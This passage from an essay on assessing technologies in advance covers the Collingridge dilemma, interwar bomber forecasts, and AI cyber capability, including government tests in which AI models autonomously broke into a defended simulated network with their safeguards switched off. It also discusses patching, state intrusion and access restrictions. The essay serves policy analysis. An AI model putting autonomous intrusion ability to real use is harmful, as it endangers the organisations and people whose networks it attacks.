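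The researchers say their figures measure expert belief, not real-world frequencies. As a measure of belief, the figures are good evidence that specialists take competition about as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, and repeating the survey could show whether events such as the White House accord have changed specialists' minds. The figures are a poor basis for calculating how much a government should spend to prevent a race.

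### The Collingridge dilemma

All these methods work better once there is more to observe, but waiting makes a technology harder to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

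Structural effects make the dilemma worse. At first, there are no responses to the technology to study. Later, some people profit from the new situation and defend it. Stock exchanges could probably have adopted batch auctions cheaply when they replaced their trading floors with computers, but few people would have seen a reason to. By the time economists had measured the race for speed, the exchanges were making money by selling speed.

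DeepMind describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for severe harms, in which developers must prepare before they have clear evidence. It works first on dangers whose causes it can already foresee and leaves more speculative ones for later. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. By that standard, changing a ranking formula is a safer experiment than releasing a model that anyone can download, because Facebook can change the formula back but a developer can't recall copies of the model.

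### The bomber forecasts

Between the world wars, many strategists tried to predict how bombers would change the choices governments faced. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that no defense could stop them and that attacks on cities would quickly break a nation's will to fight. He thought a country could protect itself only by destroying the enemy's air force first. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through."

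This was wrong about the aircraft of the time. Radar and fast fighters helped Britain defeat Germany's daytime air campaign in 1940, and people in bombed cities in both countries kept working. In 1937 British planners had estimated that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people, but air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war.

Douhet's reasoning held up better than his facts. If no defense can stop an attack and one attack can destroy a city, governments have to rely on threats of retaliation and may be tempted to strike first. Nuclear missiles met both conditions about 40 years after his book appeared. He didn't foresee that both sides might hide enough weapons to make a first strike pointless, as Wohlstetter and others later recommended.

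It would have helped to separate the claim about how governments would behave if bombers were unstoppable from the claim about when bombers would become unstoppable. The Battle of Britain disproved only the second claim. Forecasts can also change what happens. Fear of bombing made British leaders more cautious in the 1938 crisis over Czechoslovakia, but it also helped justify the radar stations and fighters that proved the forecast wrong.

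### AI that finds software flaws

AI that finds software flaws is a good technology to assess partly in advance, because researchers have measured its abilities but many people have only begun to respond to it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named cybersecurity as an area that doesn't fit neatly into the categories of misuse and accidents.

The direct assessment starts with what the models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded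 in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429.

These results don't show what a member of the public could do to a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

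Even direct measures go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded the revised trend.

How soon others get the same abilities also matters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that such models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Earlier that year, the AI Security Institute had put the gap at about four months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The institute found a gap of six to ten months in 2025. It warns that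 its newer result doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. If a gap of four to seven months persists, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, will appear between about March and June 2027.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. This is still a direct assessment. The NCSC came closer to a structural one after the Zero Energy results, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." A structural assessment would cover how those organizations, and governments, will change their behavior.

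### Less time to test patches

A patch is a correction to a program. Careful companies test patches before installing them, because a faulty one can cause a lot of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But while a company tests a patch, the original flaw remains open to attack.

Suppose a company can install a patch for a security flaw now or test it for five days first. The untested patch has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, for an expected loss of $10,000. Testing would remove this risk. If the daily chance of an intrusion through the flaw is 0.05 percent, and an intrusion costs $2 million, the delay has an expected cost of $5,000, so testing is worthwhile. If AI helps attackers raise the daily chance to 0.2 percent, the expected cost of the delay rises to $20,000, and the company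 does better to install the patch at once. It will then have more outages from faulty patches, even if it never uses AI itself.

Companies already have many more patches to deal with. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, planned to tell an audience in November that major providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also planned to say that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, had received more than a thousand patches in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks on such flaws.

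Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise partly to cheap, capable open models. None of the weaknesses were new, so many victims may have needed to catch up on basic precautions more than to rush the latest patch. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours, which leaves little time for testing.

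AI could also help defenders test patches faster. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the British government is exploring how to use advanced models in its own cyber defense. But Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

If organizations install patches sooner, the prediction will be confirmed if a larger share of those patches causes outages, and it is wrong if that share doesn't rise. The total number of outages would be misleading because it could rise just because there are more patches.

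### Earlier intrusion by states

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applies Jervis's security dilemma to computer networks. A state that wants the option of launching a cyberattack during a war may have to break into its rival's networks long beforehand, because the preparation takes time. A state that only wants to defend itself may also break in, to learn what its rival is planning. A government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell which motive is behind it, so it may assume the worst.

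AI could strengthen this incentive. It makes intrusions easier, and if it also helps defenders find and fix flaws, a state may soon lose its secret access. The state then has a reason to use that access early, much as a government that fears losing its missiles is more willing to strike first.

But AI could also weaken the incentive, because Buchanan's argument depends on slow preparation. A state whose models can break into a well-defended network in 15 hours could wait for a crisis and avoid the risk of discovery in peacetime. This would create a different danger, since governments would discover new intrusions just when they were most afraid of an attack.

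Some people are already urging governments to move quickly. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says the United States must achieve "cyber overmatch" and speed up its defenses before adversaries use AI on a large scale. Booz Allen is a defense contractor that could profit from this, so its advice is weak evidence of how urgent the danger is. A Chinese official might still take it as a sign of American plans. Martin notes that China's top intelligence official has expressed concern about American AI models.

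The dates when intruders got in would be better evidence than the number of intrusions discovered, because AI may also help investigators find old ones. Finding more unused access to rivals' power grids and similar networks will support the prediction if much of that access dates from peacetime after early 2026. If states increasingly break in only after a dispute has begun, the prediction is wrong. Governments keep many such discoveries secret, so the answer may take years to emerge.

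### Restricted access to models

Developers can restrict their most capable models to vetted users. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for security experts, while its competition with Anthropic was intensifying, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The AI Security Institute sees the time before open models catch up as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

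Such limits affect the people who don't get access. A large bank might be able to search its software for flaws months before criminals have an equally good model, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait. Foreign governments may not want to depend on an American company's permission, which gives them a reason to support open models. As open models improve, a developer achieves less by restricting its own. Governments may then try to stop developers from publishing models, but a ban in one country does little if developers elsewhere continue.

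So far, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with cyber safeguards that restrict some uses, not the whole model. The prediction will be confirmed if developers reserve the strongest cyber abilities for vetted users for longer with each new generation, or if governments limit the publication of models because of these abilities. It will be refuted if developers give everyone equally strong abilities without vetting. Delaying an entire model, as Anthropic did in November, is weaker evidence because a developer may have other reasons to do so.
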